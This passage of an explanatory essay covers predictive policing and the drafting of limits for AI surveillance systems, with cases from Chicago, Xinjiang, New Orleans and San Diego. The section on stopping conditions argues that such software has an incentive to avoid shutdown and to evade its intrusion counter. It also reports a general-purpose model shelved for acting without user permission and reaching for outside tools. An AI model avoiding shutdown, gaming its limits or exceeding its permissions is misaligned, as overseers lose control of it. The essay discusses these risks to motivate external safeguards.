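so the past patrols (*n*) multiply the true rates (λ). With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn ends up sending every patrol to B. It works like compound interest, where the account with the slightly better rate eventually holds nearly all the money. "Eventually" matters here, though. By a rough calculation, the urn would need billions of recorded crimes to bring A from half of the patrols down to a tenth. But the takeover is much faster when the gap is larger or the software discards old records, as real systems do.

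Ensign and colleagues tested such a version on data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as a proxy for true crime. Of the two areas with the most police records, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all of them. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime with a method similar to the one seismologists use to predict aftershocks. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

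Residents' reports weaken the loop because people can call from an area that no officer visits. How much they help depends on their weight in the data. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 20% in area B, A should get a third of the patrols. When reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives A about 27%. When discoveries make up 90% of the weight, A gets only 9%.

The correction is to discount what police find in places they visit often. If the software sends officers to A on 90% of days and to B on the other 10%, it should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose officers find a crime on one visit in five in both areas. In 100 days they record 18 in A and 2 in B. After the discards, about 1.8 remain from each, which correctly shows that the areas have equal crime rates. Reports from residents need no discount. In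 the simulations, the correction brought the patrol shares close to the true rates, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

It is hard to ask a detective to throw away nine records in ten, and there may be few records of serious violence to begin with. The paper mentions an alternative that keeps every record but gives each a weight that shrinks as patrols increase. In the example, 18 divided by 0.9 and 2 divided by 0.1 both equal 20.

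Both versions assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents everywhere report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues admit considerable evidence against this assumption and say that their solution might fail if it is false. The correction removes the effect of how often police visit an area, but not the effect of how they behave there.

The loop is probably weaker for violence than for drugs, because police learn of most stabbings without a patrol having to find the victim. It comes back if the builders add gun possession offenses to the data, because police mostly find those by searching people. A system for violent crime should therefore keep offenses that police discover separate from those that are reported to them, and probably leave the discovered ones out of the prediction.

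### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012, the Chicago Police Department began scoring people on their risk of gun violence. The first version of its Strategic Subject List tried to predict who would become a homicide victim from just two inputs, a person's direct and indirect links to murder victims. People with more links got higher scores. A person had a direct link if police had arrested him with someone who was later murdered, and an indirect link if they had arrested him with someone who had a direct link.

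In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list and sent their names to district commanders, with little guidance on what to do about them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list's first year for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories but were not on it.

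Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. People on the list had a homicide rate 233 times that of the average resident, but it was still only 0.7%. Being on the list did not make people less likely to become victims. It did make them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that estimate is based on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group.

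The department explained that after a shooting, officers checked the list for possible suspects, although the model was built to find potential victims. If the city had measured success by arrests, the pilot would have looked good. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot may have improved justice by identifying more shooters, but they found no reduction in gun violence.

Police replied that the results concerned an early version, which had since "evolved greatly" (Fortune, 2016). The model's developers claimed much better results for a later version, saying that 29% of its top 400 people were victims or offenders in gun violence within 18 months. But neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

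The later versions had worse problems with their data. They scored everyone police had arrested at least once in four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests could not, because the department had no identification number for victims. The models counted an arrest as an offense even if a court later acquitted the person. Scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept the same score.

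The inputs also included arrests for violence and for weapons, which could create the same loop as in the urn, but for people instead of neighborhoods. A high score could draw police attention that leads to an arrest, which would raise the person's next score. The department shut the program down in November 2019.

### Predicting victims and offering help

Heller and colleagues also used Chicago police data, but their model predicts who will be shot in the next 18 months, whether or not police arrest the shooter. They trained it on the records of almost 644,000 people, with 1,411 inputs covering age, past arrests, past victimization and the histories of associates. They tested it on an 18-month period, starting in April 2018, that was excluded from the training data.

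Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6%) suffered a gunshot injury in that period, 106 times the citywide rate. The predictions also matched the real risk of Black, white and Hispanic residents fairly closely, though they slightly overestimated it for Hispanic people at the top of the range. So biased inputs need not produce biased averages, as long as police record the target consistently for everyone. The model can still rank individuals unfairly within a group, according to the paper.

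It also misses most victims. The 83 people were 2% of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago during those months, and a third of all victims had too little contact with police to receive a score. Other cities may not need such a complicated model, since a simple statistical one found nearly as many victims.

How a city uses such a ranking matters more than which algorithm produces it. Five out of six people in the top 500 did not suffer a gunshot injury. If the city offers everyone on the list a job, some jobs will go to people who didn't strictly need them. If it sends officers to their doors, they may confront people who have done nothing. In the abstract of the published version, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) write that legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" police from using the predictions to target enforcement. They calculate that a service that halved the risk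 for the top 500 would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

One such service, the READI program in Chicago, offered men at high risk an 18-month job with cognitive behavioral therapy. It found them through a closely related model, outreach workers and other referrals. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive the offer or not. The men referred were in serious danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months.

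The program's effect is less certain. The main outcome, an index of serious violence, showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but chance could explain the drop after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. Men referred by outreach workers did much better, with large falls in both arrests and victimization, mostly among those the model also rated as high risk. Before the trial began, the researchers had planned to examine this group, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it still needs a second trial. For now, the evidence that software can find people in danger is much stronger than the evidence about how to help them.

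### Rare crimes and false alarms

Most of these difficulties get worse as the crime gets rarer. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of whom will commit a serious violent offense in the next year. Its software flags 90% of the future offenders (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are better than any real system is likely to achieve.

The software flags 900 of the 1,000 future offenders and 1% of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. The 99% figure is true and sounds impressive, but only about one in twelve of the 10,890 people on the list will commit the offense, so an officer who visits someone on it will usually be visiting a person who won't.

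Better software helps only up to a point. Even with 99.9% specificity, it would produce 999 false flags, and more than half of the people on the list would still be innocent.

A much easier way to improve the numbers is to change what the software predicts. Suppose the builders switch from serious violence to any offense on a long list, which 50,000 residents will commit. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software now flags 45,000 people correctly and 9,500 wrongly, so 83% of the flags are right, up from 8%. But it is no better at predicting serious violence. This can happen without bad faith, since the project team can honestly report that accuracy has improved tenfold.

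Rarity also leaves the software few past cases to learn from and makes success difficult to prove. A program that halved the deaths on Chicago's first list would have saved one or two people, too few to distinguish from chance. A larger category solves both problems. Chicago's model went from predicting homicide victims to predicting who would be either the victim or the offender in a shooting. Whatever the department's reasons, this change gave the model many more cases to predict, but it also put potential victims and potential shooters on one scale, although they need quite different responses.

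Some widening of the predicted event is reasonable. Nonfatal shootings are far more common than fatal ones, and whether a victim survives often depends on an inch's difference in where the bullet hits or on how fast the ambulance arrives, so Heller and colleagues lose little by predicting both. Adding simple assault or drug possession would be harder to justify, because those cases would far outnumber the ones the city cares about. A mandate should therefore name the predicted event as well as the offenses, and require fresh approval to change that event. The builders should also report results for the gravest offenses separately, so that good results on common offenses don't hide poor results on the gravest.

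West Midlands Police in England tried a narrow target when it led a government-funded project to predict who would commit a first serious offense with a gun or knife within two years, a category it called "most serious violence". Wired reported in August 2020 that the team believed the model was up to 75% accurate until it found a coding error in its definition of the training data. Without the error, accuracy fell below 20%, and the force's ethics committee refused to let the work continue in that form. If accuracy here means the share of flagged people who went on to offend, as it probably does, 75% was implausibly high for such a rare event and should have prompted someone to check the code.

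The idea has come back since. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a UK Ministry of Justice study that officials had originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry said the study was only research, on people with at least one conviction, to see whether police data could improve the risk assessments that prisons and probation officers already use. England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year, or about one for every 100,000 people. If a tool identified people with a hundred times the average risk, about one in a thousand of them would kill somebody within the year.

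Other recent projects predict where crime will happen. In August 2025 the UK government announced £4 million for prototypes of a crime-forecasting map due by 2030. Its targets included knife crime, theft and antisocial behavior. The last two are far more common than knife crime and will dominate the results unless the builders forecast them separately.

People who know policing well seem more comfortable with AI that maps crime than with AI that profiles individuals. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to rate possible uses of AI. All four groups that rated the profiling of individuals called it unacceptable. All three that rated crime maps called them a medium risk, acceptable in specific contexts with rigorous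 checks. Three groups rated predicting victims a medium risk, and two called it unacceptable. Most participants came through a network that works on racial disparities in policing, so they don't represent the public or the police at large.

Jorgensen and colleagues doubt that software can forecast crime hour by hour, but they note that police, hospital and ambulance data together can identify places where violence persists. Identifying these places is probably the best starting point for a city with a narrow mandate. It relies more on injury data than on arrest data, it doesn't single out individuals, and a false alarm means a patrol spends an hour on a quiet street.

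## Does a narrow goal also limit the methods?

A narrow goal barely limits the methods. A city that has defined violent crime and chosen good measures of it has settled what the system should achieve, but the system could still pursue that goal by tracking every phone in the city. The goal fixes only one of the five dimensions of scope, the offenses.

Suppose the software ranks its options only by how much violence each is expected to prevent. In theory, more data can't make its choices worse, because a perfect decision-maker can ignore useless records. Real software sometimes gets worse with messy data, but the builders can test for that and drop whatever doesn't help. If everyone's pharmacy purchases improved the forecast by a tenth of a percent, the software's objective would favor using them, and nothing in that objective would count against it.

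Earlier intervention looks attractive for a similar reason. If a man stabs his neighbor at night, police could have stepped in when he drew the knife, when the two argued that afternoon, or when he lost his job in the spring. An earlier visit gives them more time to change the outcome. But far more people lose their jobs than stab anyone, and a system that counts only violence ignores the burden that police visits place on all the others.

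A system for preventing violence also has a reason to police minor disorder, such as public drinking, if it makes a fight later that night even slightly more likely. James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in *The Atlantic* in 1982 that neglected disorder, such as broken windows, invites serious crime. The evidence supports only part of this theory. A 2015 review by Anthony Braga, Brandon Welsh and Cory Schnell found that crime fell where police worked on the problems of particular places, but found no significant effect from aggressive enforcement against disorderly individuals. Evidence like this can rule out intrusive methods that don't work, but the system would still have a reason to use any that do.

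In practice, a system can use only the data and equipment that somebody connects to it. But officials who are accountable for the metric the system is meant to improve also have reasons to ask for it to be connected to more.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The authorities in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, built a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform during what they called the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. The region had suffered violence, including a 2014 market bombing in its capital, Urumqi. The platform collects data about residents and flags some of them for officials to investigate.

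For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it to identify the tasks it assigned to officials. The code listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few had some connection to violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives. Others were people who avoided their neighbors and seldom used the front door, had stopped using a smartphone, used an abnormal amount of electricity, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many services that hide a user's browsing.

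One can invent a link to terrorism for nearly every item. Someone who uses a lot of electricity might be running a bomb workshop, so the app directed an official to ask why and provided a menu of answers that included new appliances, renovation and farming. Someone who gives up his smartphone might be hiding, or he might just no longer want one. Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary, demanded surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". An official who must never miss an attacker has no reason to exempt anybody, and the platform apparently collected data on everyone in Xinjiang.

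The consequences could be severe. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that new phones in the country where he lived came with the app, and she sent him the receipt as proof. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a political education camp. Such camps held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible.

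None of this required advanced technology. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as one that triggered an investigation whenever the person driving a car was not its registered owner. The researchers never logged in to the app or gained access to the central system, so they could not see how the system combined these rules or whether it also used more complex algorithms.

Human Rights Watch doubts that countering real terrorism was a central goal of the platform. Chinese law also defined terrorism and extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard could be an offense, so the official aim was less narrow than it sounded. Xinjiang is therefore a poor example of a sincere goal that led officials too far, but it does show how little the stated aim restricted them, because they could defend almost any item on the list as a possible clue to terrorism. A written limit on data or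 people would have given critics something definite to cite, although it might have changed nothing without independent courts or a free press.

Human Rights Watch judged the platform by a test from international law, under which a legitimate aim is not enough. The intrusion must also be proportionate to the aim and necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure is available. An independent body must authorize and oversee it. A city can write part of that test into the problem it gives the software.

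### Writing the limits into the problem

Let *x* be a policy, meaning everything the system does in a year. Let *V*(*x*) be the violence it should prevent, *I*(*x*) the intrusion it causes, and *L* the most intrusion the city will accept. The mandate is then:

maximize *V*(*x*)
subject to *I*(*x*) ≤ *L*, with *x* using only permitted actions and data

The first line is the objective and the second holds the constraints.

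In this invented example, a city of 500,000 people measures intrusion by how many people the system records by name in a year. The city is considering three policies, all of which use permitted actions and data.

| Policy | Serious assaults prevented | People recorded by name |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols on the blocks with the most injuries | 60 | 1,000 |
| Facial recognition in the nightlife district on weekends | 100 | 20,000 |
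| Tracking of every resident's phone and car | 150 | 500,000 |

With no limit, the software selects tracking everyone. This prevents 50 more assaults than facial recognition does. It also records 480,000 more people, but the software has no instruction to take them into account.

With a penalty for intrusion, the software maximizes *V*(*x*) − *kI*(*x*), where *k* is the harm of recording one person, measured in serious assaults. If the council decides that recording 5,000 people is as bad as one serious assault, *k* is 1/5,000. Patrols then score 59.8, facial recognition 96 and tracking everyone 50, so the software chooses facial recognition.

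The software's choice can change even if nobody amends the mandate. If violence doubles the next year and each policy prevents twice as many assaults, the scores become 119.8, 196 and 200, and the software switches to tracking everyone. A vendor could cause the same switch in an ordinary year by claiming that its tracking product prevents 200 assaults instead of 150, which would raise the tracking policy's score to 100. A penalty therefore allows any intrusion if the estimated benefit is large enough, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

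A hard ceiling of 25,000 people excludes the tracking policy in both years, whatever the vendor claims. The software chooses facial recognition each time.

Engineers have the same argument about reinforcement learning, a way of training software by rewarding good results. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) recommends constraints because penalties are hard to set. A penalty that is too small permits harm, and one that is too large keeps the software from exploring enough to learn. *ROSARL* (2023) recommends improving the reward instead of adding constraints, and it has the software estimate the right penalty itself. That may work for a robot, but a city should not let policing software set the penalty for violating residents' privacy.

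*ROSARL* also reports that earlier methods with constraints often violated them, which should worry anyone buying a system with a "hard" ceiling. Constrained problems are difficult to solve, so engineers usually convert them into easier ones. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) explains that the standard conversion resembles a penalty. Training typically increases the penalty for intrusion until the average level of intrusion falls below the limit. A vendor could therefore honestly say that it had built in the ceiling, even though the product only tends to stay under it.

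Penalizing the system only when it exceeds the ceiling has a similar flaw. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the first few people over the ceiling add almost nothing to it, so the system nearly always gains from a small overshoot. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this typically match a true constraint only as the penalty's weight approaches infinity, and that very large weights can make software overly cautious. It is safer to have a separate program count the intrusion and block any action that would exceed the ceiling.

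### How a ceiling can fail

Intrusion below a ceiling does not lower a method's score. If better patrols prevented 99 assaults while recording 1,000 people, the software would still choose facial recognition, which prevents 100 and records 20,000. The city can fix this by applying the penalty below the ceiling as well. The software would then choose the improved patrols, which would score 98.8 to facial recognition's 96.

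A ceiling also excludes some policies that many people would accept, which is a drawback. For example, it would rule out one that prevented 140 assaults while recording 26,000 people. But the council would still decide whether to raise the limit, and would have to do so openly.

The bigger weakness is that any measure of intrusion is a proxy. Suppose the vendor persuades the city to count only the people whom officers look up, treating everyone else's records like the unopened books in James Clapper's library. The tracking policy records all 500,000 residents, but officers might look up only 15,000 of them. The policy would then fall under the ceiling and be chosen for preventing 150 assaults, so the city would get the most intrusive policy while appearing to keep its limit.

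Counting people also treats a man whom one camera recognizes once the same as a man whom the system follows for a year, and it allows the system to use its whole allowance on a single neighborhood. The period matters as well, because a limit on the yearly average could allow the system to identify everyone at a week-long festival, provided it identifies few people during the rest of the year. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on the expected amount of harm from limits that must hold in every state the system enters.

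A city therefore needs separate limits on at least the number of people recorded, the number looked up, the time spent following any one person, and the share of the total that falls on any one district. Even these limits would not cover all of the harm. Many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to family or neighbors, which a count of searches would not measure. Some methods, such as reading private messages, are probably better banned than limited.

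### Permitted actions and human decisions

A mandate can list what the system may do or what it may not do. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything the drafters failed to imagine stays forbidden until someone adds it. If a city bans only facial recognition, the system can still follow people by their clothes or the way they walk. The list should also specify which records the system may combine. Plate readings and clinic addresses each reveal fairly little separately, but together they can show who visits an addiction clinic.

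Engineers can enforce such a list with an action mask, which removes forbidden options before the software chooses, or a shield, which checks each choice and blocks or replaces it if it breaks a rule. Both work only on actions that pass through them. If the mandate forbids the system from closing a bar, a mask can remove that option, but the system could still send the licensing office forty alerts about the bar in a month, which might lead officials to close it. The limits therefore also have to cover what officials do with the system's output.

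Force and detention need a stricter rule, since an apology the next day does little for someone wrongly held overnight. A person should make each of those decisions, with grounds beyond the system's alert, because the alert alone gives them little basis for judging whether it is correct.

Requiring human review is not enough if reviewers are under pressure to agree with the software. Xinjiang's platform involved people at nearly every step. Officials visited the residents it flagged, questioned them and reported whether each seemed suspicious. But the app also scored the officials on how well they completed their tasks, and during the campaign, authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. A city should protect officers who reject an alert and publish how often they do so. In Modesto, reviewers rejected one in five red-light cases. A rate near zero would suggest either that the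 software is very accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking its alerts.

"Detention" also needs a broad definition. After a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim left a police detention center, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places, and when he asked whether he should stay home, an officer said yes. This confined him without locking him up again, so a rule that required a human decision only before an arrest would not cover it. The rule would also not cover a gate that stays shut when a certain person approaches.

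### When the system must stop

A city should decide before launch what will switch the system off. The system should stop when it reaches a ceiling or can no longer measure intrusion, because a system whose counter or audit log has failed may already be over its limit. It should also stop when its authorization expires, when someone connects a data source that the mandate doesn't list, or when the share of alerts that officers confirm falls below a set level.

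The mandate should specify what stopping the system involves, including whether the cameras are turned off, what happens to searches in progress, and how dispatchers will handle calls in the meantime. If the system stops sending alerts but keeps recording, most of the intrusion continues. Someone outside the unit that runs the system should decide when to restart it, since that unit will be under pressure to get it working again.

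The software must not control its own stopping conditions either. It prevents no violence while it is off, so an objective based only on reducing violence favors policies that avoid a shutdown. The software could avoid one by staying within the ceiling or by finding actions that the counter misses.

Recent general-purpose AI models have had trouble staying within their authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, not for policing. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope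 and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. These were internal tests of one model, and OpenAI released a successor that November, but they are still a reason not to rely on instructions alone to keep a capable system within its mandate.

### Emergencies

Firm limits will sometimes prevent a rescue. Suppose a man takes a child from a playground on the 29th of the month, and a witness remembers his license plate. The plate readers could probably find the car within minutes, but the system has already used up its monthly allowance. The officer at the desk can see that this case is different, and the people who wrote the limit could not have foreseen it. If the child dies, few residents will think the city was right to keep to the limit.

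Better drafting would avoid some of these conflicts. The council could add abduction to the list of offenses and reserve part of each month's allowance for urgent cases. It could also recognize that a search for one known plate is a small intrusion. But if the witness saw no plate, police may want the location of every phone near the playground, including those of a few hundred parents. Better drafting can't make that a small intrusion, so the city has to decide whether to allow it.

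American wiretap law has one model for an emergency rule. When someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, specially designated officials can authorize a wiretap without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the tap must end and the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained. The rule lets police act at once and still gives a judge the final decision. But once a law has a faster route, people find other cases that seem to deserve it. The same provision also counts certain organized crime conspiracies as emergencies, even if nobody is in immediate danger.

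Emergencies also put pressure on officers to approve searches. An officer who refuses a search will feel responsible if the child dies, but nobody will blame him in the same way for approving one that finds nothing. Over time, "urgent" can come to mean any case that a detective cares about. This risk is greater in a campaign against terrorism because it has no clear end.

A reasonable emergency rule would require an identifiable person in immediate danger of death or serious injury. It would allow only a few extra actions, chosen in advance, and an on-call judge would have to approve them before they were used or within hours afterward. The permission would lapse after a day unless the judge renewed it, and police would then delete whatever they had collected about bystanders. It would also help to cap the number of uses and require a public review before the city could exceed the cap. Even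 in an emergency, the system should never use force or detain anyone without a human decision.

Some people would prefer a rule with no exceptions, and would let an officer break it and defend the choice afterwards. That can work when the officer risks her job, because she will probably break the rule only when she is sure. Software doesn't face that risk, so a named person should always hold the power to override a limit.

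In an emergency, police can look up a phone's past location only if somebody has stored it, so an exception for rare cases soon becomes an argument for recording everyone all the time. If the invented city kept every resident's movements for 30 days to search them in six emergencies a year, it would record 500,000 people, the same number as under the policy that its ceiling ruled out. The exception should therefore cover only data that the system already holds under its ordinary limits, or data that police start collecting once the emergency begins. Some rescues will fail as a result, and the council should say so when it adopts the rule.

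## Have narrow mandates held in practice?

Narrow mandates have often failed to hold, judging by the cities that reporters, auditors or courts have examined closely. The best-documented cases are American and involve facial recognition or license plate readers.

### New Orleans

New Orleans started with a ban in December 2020, when the city council voted 6–1 to prohibit facial recognition, predictive policing, devices that imitate cell towers to intercept phone signals, and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the vote came a month after the local news site revealed that detectives had been getting facial recognition searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. For years, the city had denied using the technology. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, told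 the council he hadn't known his department had access to it.

The ban was broad, but the council gave itself few ways to check whether it was followed. An early draft had required annual reports and council approval of new surveillance technology. The Lens later reported that the sponsor removed those provisions at the police department's request. The final version also still let the city use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had produced it, asked for it or known that someone was producing it.

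Fourteen months later, Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to undo most of the ban, The Lens reported in *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition, predictive policing* (2022). Killings were nearing levels last seen in the city in the mid-2000s. In July 2022 the council agreed to let police use facial recognition for 39 listed crimes, by 4–2 according to Insurance Journal and 5–2 according to The Lens. Two weeks later it passed a second ordinance prohibiting searches in cases about abortion or consensual sex between adults. Police also had to report every quarter how often they requested a search and whether an arrest followed.

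Insurance Journal reported a requirement for a judge's approval that is absent from the police policy and almost certainly never became law. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), published three days after that report, explains that the requirement was only in the second ordinance as first proposed by its sponsors. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked, so the council removed the requirement before voting and instead urged the court to accept information about each case.

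Under these rules, a detective with a picture of a suspected robber could ask analysts at a state center to run a search. The ACLU notes that the city also banned using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

Meanwhile, a private network sent live facial recognition alerts to New Orleans officers for about two years. The network, Project NOLA, is a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist in real time, and about 200 of the cameras now have it. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR story, the watchlist holds about 250 people, and the software finds hundreds of matches on busy days. Federal,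 state or local agencies are looking for some of the people on the list. Lagarde added others on his own initiative because he believed they were involved in felonies.

The council's list of 39 crimes had not changed, but the searches had become much wider. A detective's request involved one photograph from one case, while the live system scanned everyone who walked past certain cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter, and checked them against a watchlist that a private citizen helped write.

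The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May 2025. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* counts at least 34 arrests that followed alerts. Police had reported none of these arrests to the council. The Post found that at least four of the people arrested faced charges for nonviolent crimes. The council relied mainly on quarterly reports to check that police kept to the mandate, and this check failed because the police wrote the reports and left the alerts out.

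Anne Kirkpatrick, by then the superintendent, told NPR that she had paused the alerts in April, before the story appeared, because they might violate the ordinance. No court has decided whether they did. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) calls the alerts a clear violation. Agaro was writing for a privacy group that opposes such systems, but constant scanning of a whole street does seem to violate a ban on using the technology for surveillance.

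Two council members then proposed changing the ordinance to let police use live facial recognition. NACDL's *Big Brother in the Big Easy*, a leaflet against the proposal, objected that it would cover the whole city and let a police supervisor start tracking people whenever this would "assist in the investigation" of a listed crime. The council postponed the discussion several times, and in August 2025 one of the sponsors, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal. His spokesperson said it needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

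The withdrawal kept the old limits but left unclear what police may accept from Project NOLA. In December 2025 Lagarde said that he still ran searches for state and federal agencies, and that he sent New Orleans police "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted someone they were looking for. Whether the tips are unsolicited could matter legally, because the 2020 exception, if it still applies, lets police use a match they didn't request only if no official knew that someone was producing it. After a year of news coverage, the department can hardly claim that no official knew.

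As of late 2026, there are no reports of a new ordinance or of the live alerts resuming. Police still receive results from private facial recognition in other ways. In the opinion article *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (The Lens, 2026), a longtime worker at a local youth charity writes that a casino's software wrongly linked him to a crime and that the casino passed the false match on to police. Another opinion article, *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (The Lens, 2026), complains that nobody has been held accountable for the department's violation of the facial recognition ban.

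### San Diego

The New Orleans Police Department's draft revision prohibits facial recognition in internal administrative investigations. San Diego's police had no such rule for their plate readers, and searches made in such investigations helped end the program.

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which the Sustainability Department promoted as a way to inform residents about traffic and parking. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the campaign group PANA, reports that police took more than a year to realize that the 3,000 streetlights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, starting with serious ones such as a fatal shooting at a restaurant. Many residents objected when they found out, and by late summer 2020 the whole network was off.

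This fits Koops's definition of function creep well. The traffic system became a police system without anyone installing anything new, and the public debate started only after the change. The new use wasn't necessarily bad, though, since footage from the streetlights later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

In 2022 San Diego's city council adopted the TRUST Ordinance, under which the council decides whether police may use a surveillance technology and reviews that technology every year, with advice from a Privacy Advisory Board of residents. The police returned in 2023 with a plan to put cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights. The board advised against the plan, but the council approved both technologies. The vote counts below come from Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, the Times of San Diego and KPBS's *City Council withdraws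 SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*.

| Date | Plate readers | Streetlight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Approved, 6–3 | Approved, 7–2 |
| December 2025 | Renewed, 5–3 | Renewed |
| November 2026 | Revoked, 7–0 | Revoked, 5–2 |

The written scope for the plate readers was always much broader than "violent crime only". The version in the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) allows "legitimate law enforcement purposes", including but "not limited to" finding stolen cars and missing people. A separate list prohibits some uses, including parking enforcement, traffic enforcement and any personal use.

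In *The San Diego Police Department's Response to the Privacy Advisory Board's Questions*, police lieutenant McAndrew (2025) wrote that there were too many possible crimes and situations to list, so it was more efficient to document when officers could not use the system. Officers could therefore use it for any violation of the law that the policy didn't exclude. At the time, 1,146 people had access, and no search needed a supervisor's approval. The department did not track which types of crime the searches were for, so it could not have shown that the use was narrow even if it was.

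Some of the prohibitions seem to have held. McAndrew wrote that police had never used the readers to enforce parking or traffic rules, and nobody appears to have shown otherwise. The ban on breaking state law did not hold. California forbids local police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but the department shared it with federal agencies 62 times in 2024, according to KPBS's *SDPD stops sharing data from controversial surveillance program* (2025). It stopped in 2025 after the state attorney general's office warned that it was probably breaking the law. The department had also mistakenly let outside agencies, including Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), run nearly 13,000 searches of its database.

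The council renewed the program that December anyway. KPBS's *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (November 12, 2026) reported on a search from August 2025. Internal investigators suspected that an officer had started a sexual relationship with a woman he met while answering a domestic violence call. A sergeant searched the plate-reader records for both their cars to see whether the cars had been in the same place. He found nothing, possibly because the system deletes most records after 30 days and the encounter in question had happened in March.

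A police spokesperson confirmed that the department had used plate readers in six internal investigations. Three of the searches returned nothing useful, two supported the officers' accounts, and one confirmed misconduct.

The department says it followed the policy, because legitimate purposes "are not limited to criminal matters". Ted Womack Jr., the privacy board's vice chair, thought the search broke the policy because the woman was not a suspect. The police union complained that nobody had told it about this use, but the department disputes that claim.

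Going only by the policy's text, the department probably has the better argument. The policy lists finding the cars of "victims of a violent crime" as a legitimate purpose. The drafters presumably wanted to help victims, but the wording would also cover the search for this woman's car. Almost any official search complies with a policy this loose, so an overseer can't do much with it. The council, however, did not think it had approved this search. When council member Sean Elo-Rivera asked why police had not told the council that they could track people who weren't suspected of a crime, police chief Scott Wahl said he did not know.

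By then, residents already feared that immigration agents would get the data, and men who said that plate searches had led police to the wrong person were suing the city. The news led council member Raul Campillo to withdraw his support for the program, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor announced that he would not issue one. On November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to revoke permission for the plate readers. KPBS reports a separate 5–2 vote to revoke permission for the streetlight cameras. The Union-Tribune mentions only the 7–0 vote and describes it as ending a system of cameras and plate readers, so readers could easily think that vote covered both.

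Police deny any misuse. They say the readers have helped them solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. Wahl said it would be harder to solve crimes and find suspects without the readers. These are the department's own figures, and they may include many cases that officers would have solved anyway. They also don't show how many cases involved violence. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) lists 208 arrests and 223 recovered vehicles for one year, which suggests that car theft made up much of the work.

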